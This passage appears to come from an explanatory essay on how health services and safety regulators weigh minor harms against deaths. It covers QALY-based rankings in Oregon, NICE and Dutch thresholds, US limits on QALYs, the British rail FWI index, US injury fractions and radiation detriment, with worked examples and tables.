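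Few people protested openly in the 2005 interviews. The researchers excluded two of the 75 participants for doing so, one of whom called the person trade-offs "disgusting" and compared them to asking which child a parent loves more. They also excluded two people whose answers were too confused to interpret. People taking an online survey don't explain their answers aloud, so it would be hard to tell any of these four from someone with a considered moral view.

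Some equivalence refusals may also follow from a philosophical position. John Taurek proposed tossing a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that he also thought people may save themselves from a serious harm even if a stranger then suffers a somewhat worse one, and that a rescuer may take the viewpoint of anyone involved. On this view, a health service may help either 100 people with paraplegia or 100 who are dying, but it may not choose to treat toenails instead. About a quarter of the British participants gave answers that this view could explain. Probably few of them had heard of Taurek, but many people may share his intuition that someone facing paralysis has no duty to give way to someone facing death.

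How researchers should treat refusals depends on which explanation is right. If people are confused, researchers should improve the questions and give respondents more time. The British survey took about six minutes on average, and earlier studies found that group discussion could change people's answers. Peasgood and colleagues planned to test whether the results change when respondents must choose between two groups and can't call them equal. Forcing a choice might help people who are avoiding a hard decision, but it would misrepresent anyone who thinks the groups are equal.

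Protest answers are closer to missing data. Leaving them out is reasonable if protesters would otherwise have answered like everybody else, but that is doubtful when they object to ranking patients at all. If a refusal expresses a moral conviction, it is a real answer, which is that no rate exists. The conviction may be wrong, but an analyst who drops the refusals can't present the average of the remaining answers as the public's view.

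Peasgood and colleagues describe several ways researchers deal with people who never trade. Some researchers report them separately, some assign them a very small willingness to trade, and some drop them for misunderstanding the task. The choice can matter more than anything the other respondents say, as it would if 29 people out of 100 said that 10,000 cures of a nail infection equal one life and the other 71 said that no number does.

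| Treatment of the 71 refusals | Cures equal to one life | Deaths equal to 1,000,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10,000 | 100 |
| Give each infection a weight of zero, then average the weights | 34,483 | 29 |
| Record each refusal as 1,000,000 cures, then average the numbers | 712,900 | 1.4 |
| Take the median answer | No number | None |

The third row depends on the arbitrary number used to record a refusal. Recording each refusal as a billion cures would raise the average to about 710 million. The second row avoids this problem, but it still gives a rate that 71 people said did not exist. The median reflects the majority's answer, but the 29 people who named a number have no influence on it.

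## QALYs in decisions about health spending

A health service with a fixed budget can avoid weighing minor cures against lives less easily than a survey respondent can, because it can't spend the same money on both. In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost per QALY on a single list, which put dental work next to life-saving surgery. England and the Netherlands still use QALYs but give extra weight to severe illness, while US law restricts their use.

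### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon's legislators stopped Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, from paying for most organ transplants in order to fund basic care. That December a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia while his family was raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line and limit the services covered instead of the number of people. Under a 1989 law, a Health Services Commission would rank treatments, and legislators would decide how far down the list to fund. *The Oregon Plan*, written before the scheme took effect, reports much praise for its openness and its use of community values.

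The commission's first draft, in May 1990, ranked about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment by a simple formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{cost of treatment}}{\text{gain in quality weight} \times \text{years the gain lasts}}$$

Oregon ranked treatments by their cost per QALY gained, lowest first. Doctors estimated how patients would do with and without each treatment. The quality-of-life weights came from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which was developed from Fanshel and Bush's 1970 index, and from a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations.

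In his 1991 article *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, the physician David Hadorn picked out two pairs of adjacent items from the draft. The costs per QALY differ slightly from those calculated from the other columns, because those columns are rounded.

| Rank | Treatment | Gain in weight | Years | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $117.60 |
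| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 |
| 376 | Splints for a painful jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $122.20 |
| 377 | Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $122.50 |

In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo grows outside the womb, and the woman can bleed to death. Surgery gains her about 34 QALYs, and capping a tooth gains 0.32, so under the formula saving one woman's life is equal to capping about 107 teeth. The surgery also costs about 105 times as much, so the two treatments ended up side by side because their costs per QALY are nearly the same.

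### A duty to rescue or faulty numbers

Hadorn thought the draft had exposed a conflict between cost-effectiveness analysis, which adds up benefits across patients, and people's strong feeling that they must save someone whose life is in danger if they can. He thought no correction to the draft could remove this conflict. He called the feeling the Rule of Rescue, a phrase the bioethicist Albert Jonsen had introduced a few years earlier. On this view, the public was right to expect appendix surgery to rank far above jaw splints, however cheap the splints were.

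David Eddy, another physician, defended cost-effectiveness analysis in the same journal that year and put much of the blame on how the commission had applied it. A single line on the list could cover patients with very different prospects, and the cost estimates were rough. For example, if capping a tooth had really cost $150, its score would have been about $470 per QALY, four times that of the surgery.

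The weights were also doubtful. The commission had taken them from ratings, in which respondents give nothing up. Erik Nord argued in 1993 that the Quality of Well-Being scale put minor problems much too far from full health, judging by people's answers in person trade-offs. If a damaged tooth lowers quality of life by 0.01 instead of 0.08, capping it costs about $950 per QALY.

People also misread the ranks. Tooth-capping ranked above surgery because it was cheap, not because anyone valued a tooth more than a woman's life. A budget that covered even the top quarter of the list would have paid for all four treatments, so their order would not have affected patients.

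Better data would probably have changed the tooth treatment's rank. But the formula would still have let some other minor treatment rank beside a life-saving one, since any treatment with a small benefit can reach the top if it is cheap enough. Ubel and his colleagues designed their 1996 experiment with cysts and appendicitis partly to explain why Oregon's list had failed. Correcting the costs would not satisfy the students who said that no number of cured cysts could equal a saved life. Hadorn's argument also has a gap, because a strong urge to rescue people doesn't prove a duty to do so no matter how much others lose.

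In early 1991, the commission replaced the list with one that sorted treatments into 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then by treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement in quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments using data on outcomes and the quality-of-life scale, then moved items by hand when the order looked unreasonable. Cost played almost no part in the ranking. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, describe the resulting list of 714 pairs as a cost-utility formula combined with public attitudes and values. Appendix surgery now ranked above jaw splints because it was in a higher category, regardless of how many splints could be provided instead.

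Oregon's legislators agreed to pay for the first 587 lines of a slightly shorter version of the list, but the state needed federal permission to change Medicaid. In August 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration refused because it said the public's ratings relied on stereotypes about disabled people and so violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the ratings, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in 1993. The state began using it in 1994.

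### The price of a QALY in England

NICE judges one new treatment at a time, which avoids the odd adjacent rankings in Oregon's list. It divides the treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs, both relative to current care, and compares the result with a threshold. A medicine that costs £60,000 more than current care and adds 2 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY.

For more than twenty years the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000. In April 2026 it rose to between £25,000 and £35,000. Merron (2026), a health minister, explained in *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government had agreed to the rise as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. The rise was therefore not based on a finding that health had become more valuable. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, in addition to the current 70 or so. At first the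 new range covered only technology appraisals, which deal mainly with medicines. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have their own range, £100,000 to £300,000.

Under a single threshold, the NHS pays the same for a QALY whether it comes from a longer life or a better one, so the quality weights determine how illness is traded against death. NICE's severity weights change this trade-off by multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for patients who would lose most of their remaining health. Wailoo describes a second way to qualify, based on the absolute shortfall, which is the number of QALYs a patient loses rather than the share. NICE applies whichever test gives the higher weight.

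| Weight | Share of remaining QALYs lost | QALYs lost | Standard range per unweighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.85 | Under 12 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 | £30,000–£42,000 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more | £42,500–£59,500 |

NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year before it applies either test. The 20-year-old in Wailoo's earlier example lost 35 QALYs, which would easily qualify for the top weight without discounting. Discounting reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs, so the weight is only 1.2. From the age of about 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so older patients can normally qualify for extra weight only through the share of their remaining QALYs that they lose.

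The weights make an imminent death count for more than the same number of QALYs lost to moderate illness. They also make some deaths count for more than others, because NICE measures severity in the patients who would receive the treatment. Suppose an emergency treatment and a drug for high blood pressure each prevent 1,000 deaths, and each death would have meant the loss of 20 QALYs. The emergency patients would soon die without treatment, so their 20,000 QALYs count as 34,000. Most people with high blood pressure have long lives ahead, so the 20,000 QALYs the drug saves get no extra weight. Preventing 588 deaths at the last moment therefore counts as much as preventing 1,000 in advance. Someone who believes in a duty to rescue may approve of this, but the people whose deaths the drug would prevent would lose just as much by dying.

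Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE chose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and their cut-offs, to cost about as much as an older rule, not by measuring how much more important severe illness is. The older rule gave a weight of around 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients expected to live less than two years. The new rule met the aim of keeping costs similar, with an average weight of 1.116 when applied to 464 earlier decisions and 1.125 in 91 decisions made under it. About 65% of those 91 decisions got no extra weight, and 11% got the highest.

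The public may want NICE to weight severity differently. According to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, people start to give priority at a much lower level of severity than NICE does, and they put more relative value on health gains at almost every level. A public dialogue run by NICE also recommended a survey to test whether its weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. Giving extra weight to moderately severe illness would narrow the gap between that illness and death, while raising only the top weight would widen the gap.

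The new EQ-5D weights again changed how much quality of life counts against length of life in 2026, mostly in favour of longer life. With the average changes that Biz and colleagues found, the cost per QALY of a treatment that only improves quality of life would rise from £20,000 to £32,000, while that of a cancer treatment would fall from £20,000 to about £17,800. The higher threshold offsets only part of the first treatment's rise. In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, NICE judged that the new values were unlikely to alter the severity weight in most appraisals, so severity weighting won't usually offset the shift either.

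Under any threshold, paying for a treatment also takes money from the care of other, unidentified patients. Suppose a treatment saves someone from immediate death and gains 20 QALYs. At the top of the threshold range, with the highest severity weight, the NHS could pay £1.19 million for it. One estimate for 2016/17 is that the NHS produces an extra QALY elsewhere for about £8,000. Spent elsewhere, that money would have gained about 149 QALYs, as much as preventing more than seven deaths that would each lose 20 QALYs. The estimate is several years old and health care has become more expensive, but an extra QALY would have to cost about seven times as much for the gains and losses to be equal. A rule that favours identifiable patients in danger can therefore lead to more deaths and illness among others.

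### The Dutch scale of burden

The Netherlands builds severity into the price instead of the QALYs. Zorginstituut Nederland, the institute that advises the health minister on what basic insurance should cover, measures the burden of an illness by its proportional shortfall, as in the first of NICE's two tests. It then sets a maximum price per QALY for each band:

| Burden of illness | Maximum per QALY |
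|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | €20,000 |
| 0.41 to 0.70 | €50,000 |
| 0.71 to 1.00 | €80,000 |

These figures still applied in October 2025, according to MAUG's *Naar maatschappelijk aanvaardbare prijzen voor dure medicijnen* (2025), a joint report by the institute and two Dutch regulators. An expert group had recommended a single value for all health policy, provisionally €50,000, but the institute kept the three bands while it prepared a revised framework for 2026. One principle of the revision is that society should pay more per QALY for patients who are more severely ill.

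Illnesses with a burden below 0.10 have no price in the table. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe this limit as 0.1 QALYs a year, but the official scale uses a share of remaining healthy life. The two measures agree for someone in otherwise full health whose condition lowers their weight by 0.1 for the rest of their life. They differ for short illnesses. If a person with 40 healthy years left loses 0.2 QALYs to an illness that lasts only this year, the loss is above 0.1 QALYs a year, but the burden is 0.005.

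In practice the limit is a presumption that the institute can depart from. The institute asks separately whether an illness is serious enough for shared insurance and whether patients could pay for the treatment themselves, and its advisers weigh all the criteria together. The presumption still comes close to limited aggregation, because a very mild ailment ranks no higher on the scale when more people have it.

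In the earlier example, a thousand people live for forty years with a weight lowered by 0.25. Together they lose 10,000 QALYs. Each loses a quarter of their remaining healthy life, so the Dutch limit is €20,000 per QALY, or €200 million to prevent the whole loss. Someone who faces immediate death and would lose 50 QALYs falls in the top band, where the limit for preventing that death is €4 million. The table shows how far the rules differ in these two cases and in the epidemic of five-week illnesses, which also causes a total loss of 10,000 QALYs. Its figures are not discounted.

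| Rule | Deaths with the same priority as the chronic illness | Deaths with the same priority as the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Every QALY counts the same | 200 | 200 |
| English severity weights | 118 | 118 |
| Dutch bands | 50 | No price in the table |

All three rows use the same quality weights and count each death as 50 QALYs lost. They differ only in how much priority a government gives to people who stand to lose nearly everything. A government can build that priority into a spending rule without implying that the illness is less bad than its QALY loss indicates.

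Because the maximum price rises in bands, an increase in burden from 0.40 to 0.41 lifts it from €20,000 to €50,000 per QALY, although the patients are hardly any worse off. The top band may also be too generous. MAUG cites one estimate that an extra QALY costs about €73,600 in Dutch specialist care, and another that it costs €41,000 in hospital care for heart disease. If these estimates are right, a medicine bought at €80,000 per QALY probably causes a net loss of health.

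Dutch ministers sometimes pay more than the limit. In a letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief financiële arrangementen geneesmiddelen 2025* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), the government estimates that €74.3 million of its 2024 spending on expensive medicines was unlikely to be cost-effective. That is nearly a fifth of the €399.4 million it spent on medicines for which the institute had recommended a specific discount. The government paid because it thought patients should have access to medicines that work. The formal Dutch scale already favours severe illness, but ministers still depart from it under the same pressure that led Oregon to abandon its first list.

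### Restrictions in the United States

American law limits the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance for older people and some disabled people, from using a price per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The ban also covers similar measures that value a life less because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but barred it from using evidence that places less value on extending the lives of people who are old, disabled or terminally ill.

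In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, asked Congress to go further and ban QALYs in both Medicare and Medicaid in its report *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*. The Council's main concern was the problem Harris called double jeopardy. It also objected that short questionnaires miss much of what matters to patients, and that people with rare disorders are disadvantaged because there is little research on their treatments.

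The National Council on Disability's evidence consists mainly of interviews, ethical arguments and cases of patients in other countries who couldn't get medicines. The ethical arguments are the strongest, for the reasons already discussed. The foreign cases are harder to interpret, because a health service may refuse a medicine mainly over its price, and any test of value for money might have led to the same refusal. The council acknowledges that there is no general agreement on whether QALYs discriminate, and that no single alternative does everything QALYs do. It recommends methods such as multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score a treatment on several benefits and give each its own weight. To set those weights, officials would still have to decide how much a longer life counts compared with relief from illness.

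Some federal agencies are not allowed to use QALYs for coverage decisions, while others use them often, and private insurers are largely free to do so. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule that prohibits organisations receiving its money, including state Medicaid programmes, from denying or limiting care based on any measure that assigns less value to extending life because of disability. The rule still allows some uses of QALYs, such as comparing two pain treatments that don't affect length of life, because that comparison doesn't involve valuing longer life.

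Congress has considered a broader ban but not passed one. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a bill against QALY-based prices in all federal health programmes (Ripon Advance, *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act*). The bill went to a Senate committee and did not become law. The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* would prohibit "quality-adjusted life years and similar measures" in coverage and payment decisions. PIPC, a campaign group that supports the 2025 bill, says it would extend the existing Medicare limits to every federal programme, including Medicaid (*Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act*, 2025). The bill-tracking site Congress Docket (2025) lists no action after 10 June 2025, when the House received the bill and referred it to two committees.

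### The equal value of life years

Some American analysts have kept a common scale but changed how it treats survival. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses drug prices, devised the equal value of life years, or evLY. It gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, 0.851, which is the average for the US population. Improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs:

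$$\text{evLYs} = (\text{years added} \times 0.851) + (\text{other years} \times \text{gain in quality weight})$$

Measuring in evLYs answers the double jeopardy objection. Someone with 40 years left at a weight of 0.5 loses 20 QALYs by dying, and someone of average health with the same 40 years loses about 34. The epidemic's loss of 10,000 QALYs therefore equals 500 deaths of the first kind or 294 of the second. In evLYs, each person loses about 34 by dying, so the epidemic's loss equals 294 deaths of either kind. Treatments that don't affect length of life, such as a cure for blindness, get the same score on both measures, so preventing a disability still counts as a benefit.

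Treatments are harder to compare when they change both the length of life and its quality. Suppose a woman will die without treatment, and doctors can offer her one of three drugs. The weights in the table are her own.

| Drug | Years added | Her quality weight | QALYs | evLYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| C | 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

Drugs A and B score the same in evLYs, although B gives her the same ten years with much less illness. Drug A scores higher than C, although she would gladly give up the tenth year to feel better during the other nine. An insurer that maximised evLYs would choose A over C for her, even though she would prefer C and no one else would benefit from the choice.

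The score also depends on whether a manufacturer delivers the benefit in one drug or two. Suppose the woman takes drug A, and a second drug then raises her weight from 0.5 to 0.8. She would live those ten years even without the second drug, so the improvement counts and adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 evLYs. The two drugs together score 11.5, more than the 10 evLYs for ten years in full health, while drug B gives her the same benefit and scores 8.5. At $100,000 per evLY, the pair could cost $1.15 million and drug B only $851,000.

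The institute publishes both QALYs and evLYs, so an insurer can at least see when a treatment's value depends on how life with a disability is counted. If the two totals lead to different decisions, the insurer must choose between giving equal credit for everyone's survival and using a score that reflects what each patient would want.

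## Safety rules that count injuries as fractions of a death

American law restricts QALYs in public health insurance, but American road-safety regulators use them to work out what fraction of a death each injury represents. British railways also publish accident totals as equivalent deaths. Under both systems, officials look up each injury's fraction in a table and add it to the number of deaths, rather than adding up QALYs for each accident.

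### The British railway index

RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, combines deaths and injuries in an index called Fatalities and Weighted Injuries (FWI):

$$\text{FWI} = \text{deaths} + \sum_i n_i \times w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of injuries in class $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of one such injury, as a fraction of a death. RSSB's glossary *GB mainline railway* gives two sets of weights, named after the 1995 and 2013 versions of the regulations on reporting accidents at work. The table compares the two sets on the same events.

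| What happens | 1995 classes | 2013 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies within a year of the accident | 1 | 1 |
| A worker breaks a leg | 1/10 | 1/8 |
| A passenger breaks a leg and goes straight to hospital | 1/10 | 1/40 |
| A passenger sprains an ankle and goes straight to hospital | 1/200 | 1/40 |
| A worker sprains an ankle and misses two weeks of work | 1/200 | 1/100 |
| A worker sprains an ankle and misses five days of work | 1/200 | 1/1,000 |
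| A passenger bruises an arm and goes home | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| A passenger sees a train kill someone and suffers shock | 1/200 | 1/1,000 |

RSSB switched to the 2013 set on 21 January 2021, mainly to match its injury classes to the current regulations, according to its *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). The biggest change was for passengers. RSSB used to separate major injuries from minor ones, but it now asks only whether the passenger went to hospital from the scene.

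The origin of the fractions is less clear. In 2007 and 2008 RSSB ran a research project, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries*, to develop weights with "clear robust justification". But the injury classes follow the reporting rules, which sort people partly by where they went after the accident or how long they were off work. If a cautious ambulance crew takes a passenger with a sprain to hospital, the injury counts 25 times as much as it would if the passenger went home and saw a doctor the next day.

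QALYs give a rough check on the weights. If a death loses 40 QALYs, a weight of 1/8 represents a loss of 5 QALYs. For workers, the class with this weight covers amputations and loss of sight, but also a broken wrist. If a broken wrist lowers someone's quality of life by 0.3 for three months, the loss is 0.075 QALYs, and the index weights it more than 60 times too heavily. The weight may still be about right as an average over the class, but it would mislead anyone who used it to evaluate a safety measure that mostly prevents broken wrists.

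### The same accidents under two sets of weights

In the year to March 2011, RSSB recorded 40 accidental deaths, 395 major injuries, about 11,000 minor injuries and 1,331 cases of shock or trauma on the main line. It left out 208 suicides and suspected suicides. The index for the year was 100.4. The last column below shows the index recalculated with the newer weights.

| | Deaths | Index, old weights | Index, new weights |
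|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 8 | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Workforce | 1 | 22.9 | 27.8 |
| Public | 31 | 34.8 | 33.9 |
| Total | 40 | 100.4 | 110.3 |

The recalculation is approximate because the old classes don't match the new ones exactly. It assumes that every passenger with a major injury went straight to hospital, that every major injury to a worker still belongs in the top class, and that all cases of shock count as 1/1,000. It also assumes that the 571 workers with a reportable minor injury (more than three days off work) were all off for more than a week. If none of them were, the workforce figure would be 22.7 and the total 105.2. The new weights therefore raise the year's total by roughly 5% to 10% for the same accidents.

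For passengers, the new weights change the makeup of the index more than its total. Under the old weights, 240 major injuries contributed 24 to the index, and 1,201 lesser injuries treated in hospital contributed 6. Under the new weights, the major injuries contribute 6 and the lesser ones 30. The average old weight across both groups was about 1/48, fairly close to the new 1/40, so merging them doesn't distort the total very much. But if a station redesigned its stairs so that people who fell sprained their ankles instead of breaking their hips, the old index would fall sharply, while the new one wouldn't change if they still went to hospital.

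A change of weights can also distort a trend. The index fell by 23% that year, from 130.0 to 100.4. If RSSB had switched weights between the two years without recalculating the first year's figures, the index would have appeared to fall by 15%, and harm to passengers would have appeared to rise by 26% instead of 10%.

The industry took care to avoid this. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual Report of Health and Safety on Britain's Railways* (2021) explains that the regulator also applied the new classes to earlier years. The accident database keeps both scores for each casualty, according to Chenneour-Adams's guide for its users, *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions*.

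A change in reporting rules can change the index even when the weights stay the same. After the 2013 regulations came in, London Underground no longer had to report some accidents judged to be the injured person's own fault. The Office of Rail and Road's *Rail Safety Statistics* (2015) describes how these injuries moved from the higher class of minor injury to the lower one. An injury of the same severity then counted for a fifth as much.

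The 2021 report from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, also gives a weight of 0.1 to a worker's injury that leads to more than seven days off, whereas RSSB's glossary gives 0.01. The higher figure may be a misprint, because the report says its method mirrors RSSB's and the regulator had used 0.01 the year before. However, the regulator printed 0.1 again the following year. At 0.1, the 571 injuries in the example would add 57 to the index, more than all the deaths, instead of about 6.

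### The value of preventing a fatality

Rail companies also use the index to decide which safety measures to pay for. RSSB advises them to multiply the expected reduction in risk, measured in FWI, by the value of preventing a fatality. This value is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is £2 million, but this is not a measure of how much money any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

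Suppose platform barriers would keep 40 passengers a year out of hospital. Under the new weights that is 1 FWI, worth £2 million a year. Under the old weights it would have been worth £400,000 if the injuries were all sprains and £8 million if they were all broken legs. The law requires British rail companies to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the choice of weights can affect which measures they must adopt.

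Road-safety economists tried to derive such ratios from people's preferences. In 1988, Britain's Department of Transport began basing the value of a road death on willingness to pay, but it still valued non-fatal injuries by the human capital approach, which mainly counts lost output and the cost of treatment. TRL's *Re-valuation of the Cost of Road Accident Casualties* describes the work to put both on the same basis. Until then, the ratio of an injury to a death compared values measured in different ways. For example, a pensioner's broken hip costs little in lost output, even if the pensioner would pay a lot to avoid it.

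Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and Peter Philips reported the main study in 1995. They asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of various road injuries, and gave them standard gambles between living with an injury and risking death for a cure. Either method can express an injury as a fraction of a death. Someone who would pay £50 to lower the risk of a serious injury, and £100 for the same reduction in the risk of death, values the injury at half a death. If the same person would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be cured of the injury, the fraction from the gamble is a tenth.

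In the real answers, too, willingness to pay produced much higher ratios than the gambles. The researchers trusted the gambles more because the sums people offered varied too little with the size of the risk reduction and the severity of the injury. If people name a similar sum for almost any improvement in safety, every injury will look nearly as bad as death. That is a good reason to distrust the higher ratios, but the lower ones may also be wrong, since gambles also reflect how people feel about risk. British road appraisal has since valued a serious injury at roughly a tenth of a death.

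In 1999 Jones-Lee and other colleagues used the comparison in reverse, to find the value of preventing a death. They asked what people would pay for a quick and complete cure of a fairly minor injury, then used gambles to find how bad that injury was compared with death. If someone would pay £2,000 for the cure, and would also accept a 0.2% risk of death to get it, the implied value of preventing a death is £2,000/0.002 = £1 million. This method spares people from putting a price on tiny changes in risk, but a small difference in the risk they accept has a large effect on the result. If they accepted only a 0.1% risk, the value would be £2 million.

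### American injury fractions

The US Department of Transportation uses the same idea under the name "value of a statistical life". Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Analysts value an injury at a fixed fraction of this sum for its class on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors designed mainly to show how far an injury threatens life. When someone has several injuries, the worst one determines the class.

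FMCSA, which regulates trucks and buses, uses the department's current fractions in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*. The table's last column gives older ratios from *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, part of an analysis of a proposed rule on how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

| Worst injury | Current fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million | Older ratio (2009 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
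| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.0028 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.0437 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 0.0808 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 0.2008 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 0.6682 |

The current fractions come from QALYs. As the US Department of Transportation (2011) explains, Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller rated each type of injury by its severity and duration, and calculated the share of the victim's remaining quality-adjusted life that would be lost. The department then grouped the results by class. If people with serious injuries have 40 QALYs ahead of them, a fraction of 0.105 means that they lose 4.2 on average. The fraction is the same as the proportional shortfall that NICE calculates for illnesses, but here it is multiplied by the value of a death.

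Once the fractions are in a table, analysts no longer need to work with QALYs. FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) applies them "in lieu of QALY estimates". All the doubts about quality weights still apply, but they are harder to see. Grouping injuries into classes adds another problem, because an injury that nearly kills someone but heals completely can fall in a higher class than one that leaves them in pain for life.

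The older ratios compare the full cost of each injury with the full cost of a death, including medical bills and lost work as well as lost quality of life. This may partly explain why a critical injury has a higher ratio in that column. Someone who survives with severe brain damage may need decades of care, which adds to the cost of the injury but not to the cost of a death. FMCSA instead counts the economic costs separately and adds them to the value of the lost QALYs.

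American regulators multiply the injuries that a rule would prevent by these ratios and add the deaths prevented, to get the number of "equivalent lives saved". Consider a rule on stronger seats that would cost $500 million a year and prevent 10 deaths, 100 serious injuries, 1,000 moderate ones and 10,000 minor ones. With the current fractions, the total is

$$10 + (100 \times 0.105) + (1{,}000 \times 0.047) + (10{,}000 \times 0.003) = 97.5$$

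The rule costs about $5.1 million per equivalent life saved, well under $14.2 million, so it looks worthwhile. If only deaths are counted, it costs $50 million per life saved and looks like a poor use of money. The total of 97 equivalent lives is the better guide to whether to adopt the rule, because it includes the benefit of sparing 11,100 people an injury. But it would be wrong for a minister to announce that the rule "saves 97 lives", because it prevents 10 deaths and the other 87 are injuries converted into equivalent deaths.

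In 2013, the US Department of Transportation told analysts to test their results with a lower and a higher value of a statistical life, $5.2 million and $12.9 million, but left its 2011 injury table unchanged. The test shows how much the dollar benefits depend on the value assigned to a death, but not whether a moderate injury is 4.7% as bad as a death, because the same fraction applies at every value.

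### Detriment from radiation

Radiation protection uses a different method, since most of the harm from low doses consists of cancers that may appear decades later. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national rules follow, combines fatal and non-fatal cancers in a measure called detriment. In its 2007 recommendations, the detriment for each type of cancer is

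$$D = (F + qN) \times L, \quad q = q_{\min} + k(1 - q_{\min})$$

$F$ is the number of fatal cases, $N$ the number of non-fatal cases and $k$ the share of cases that are fatal. $L$ is the healthy life lost to that cancer, relative to the average for all cancers. The weight $q$ for a non-fatal case has a minimum of 0.1 for most cancers, 0.2 for thyroid cancer and 0 for skin cancer, and it rises with $k$. The commission therefore assumes that surviving a cancer is worse the more often that cancer is fatal.

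| Cancer | Deaths per 100 cases | Weight of a non-fatal case | Detriment per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 48 | 0.53 | 73 |
| Breast | 29 | 0.36 | 70 |
| Thyroid | 7 | 0.26 | 40 |
| Skin | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

Thyroid cancer shows how far detriment can differ from the number of deaths. Of the 100 patients, 7 die and the other 93 count as about 24 more deaths. The commission then raises the total by 29% because thyroid cancer tends to take more years of healthy life than the average cancer. It also assumes that survivors suffer more from cancers with higher death rates, which is plausible when treatment is harsh but is a convention rather than a finding from patients. As a result, a disfiguring skin cancer that almost never kills adds almost nothing to detriment.

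The commission puts detriment at about 5.7% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose, for all cancers plus a small addition for inherited disease. If a million people each received a thousandth of a sievert, the total detriment would be 57. Reporting this as 57 deaths would be wrong, because the total also counts each survivor as a fraction of a death. The commission also advises against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses over large populations.

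Detriment also differs from the railway index in giving more weight to cancers that take more years of life. RSSB and the US Department of Transportation count every death the same. In each of the four years to March 2011, an elderly passenger died after falling on an escalator. Each death counted as 1, just as a 25-year-old track worker's would have. John Harris might approve, since he thought a longer future didn't make a death worse. But it is awkward to use QALYs to set the injury fractions and then ignore them when comparing deaths.

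### What a total can hide

A common unit is useful where one safety measure creates another danger. RSSB gives the example of slowing trains in extreme weather, which makes derailments less likely but delays passengers. Delayed passengers crowd onto platforms, where some fall and others attack staff. If managers counted only deaths in derailments, they would impose too many speed limits. Weighing a small chance of many deaths against a near certainty of several broken bones requires some exchange rate, and it is better for every company to use the same one than for each manager to guess.

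Including injuries also makes the index steadier than a count of deaths, which can vary widely by chance. The Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025) reports 12 deaths on the main line in the year to March 2025, excluding trespassers and suicides, up from 5 the year before. With RSSB's current weights, injuries and deaths together total at least 70 FWI, up by about a fifth. That increase probably reflects the change in safety better than the doubling in deaths does, though deaths make up only about a sixth of the total.

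Deaths and the index can move in opposite directions. Among passengers and the public, deaths fell from 8 in 2005/06 to 4 in 2014/15 while the index rose from 42.4 to 47.9, according to the Office of Rail and Road. The index rose mainly because major injuries added 7.2 more to it than before. Minor injuries added another 2.2. Rail travel had also grown, so the rise doesn't mean that each journey had become more dangerous. Between 2005/06 and 2006/07, deaths rose from 8 to 9 but the index fell to 41.3.

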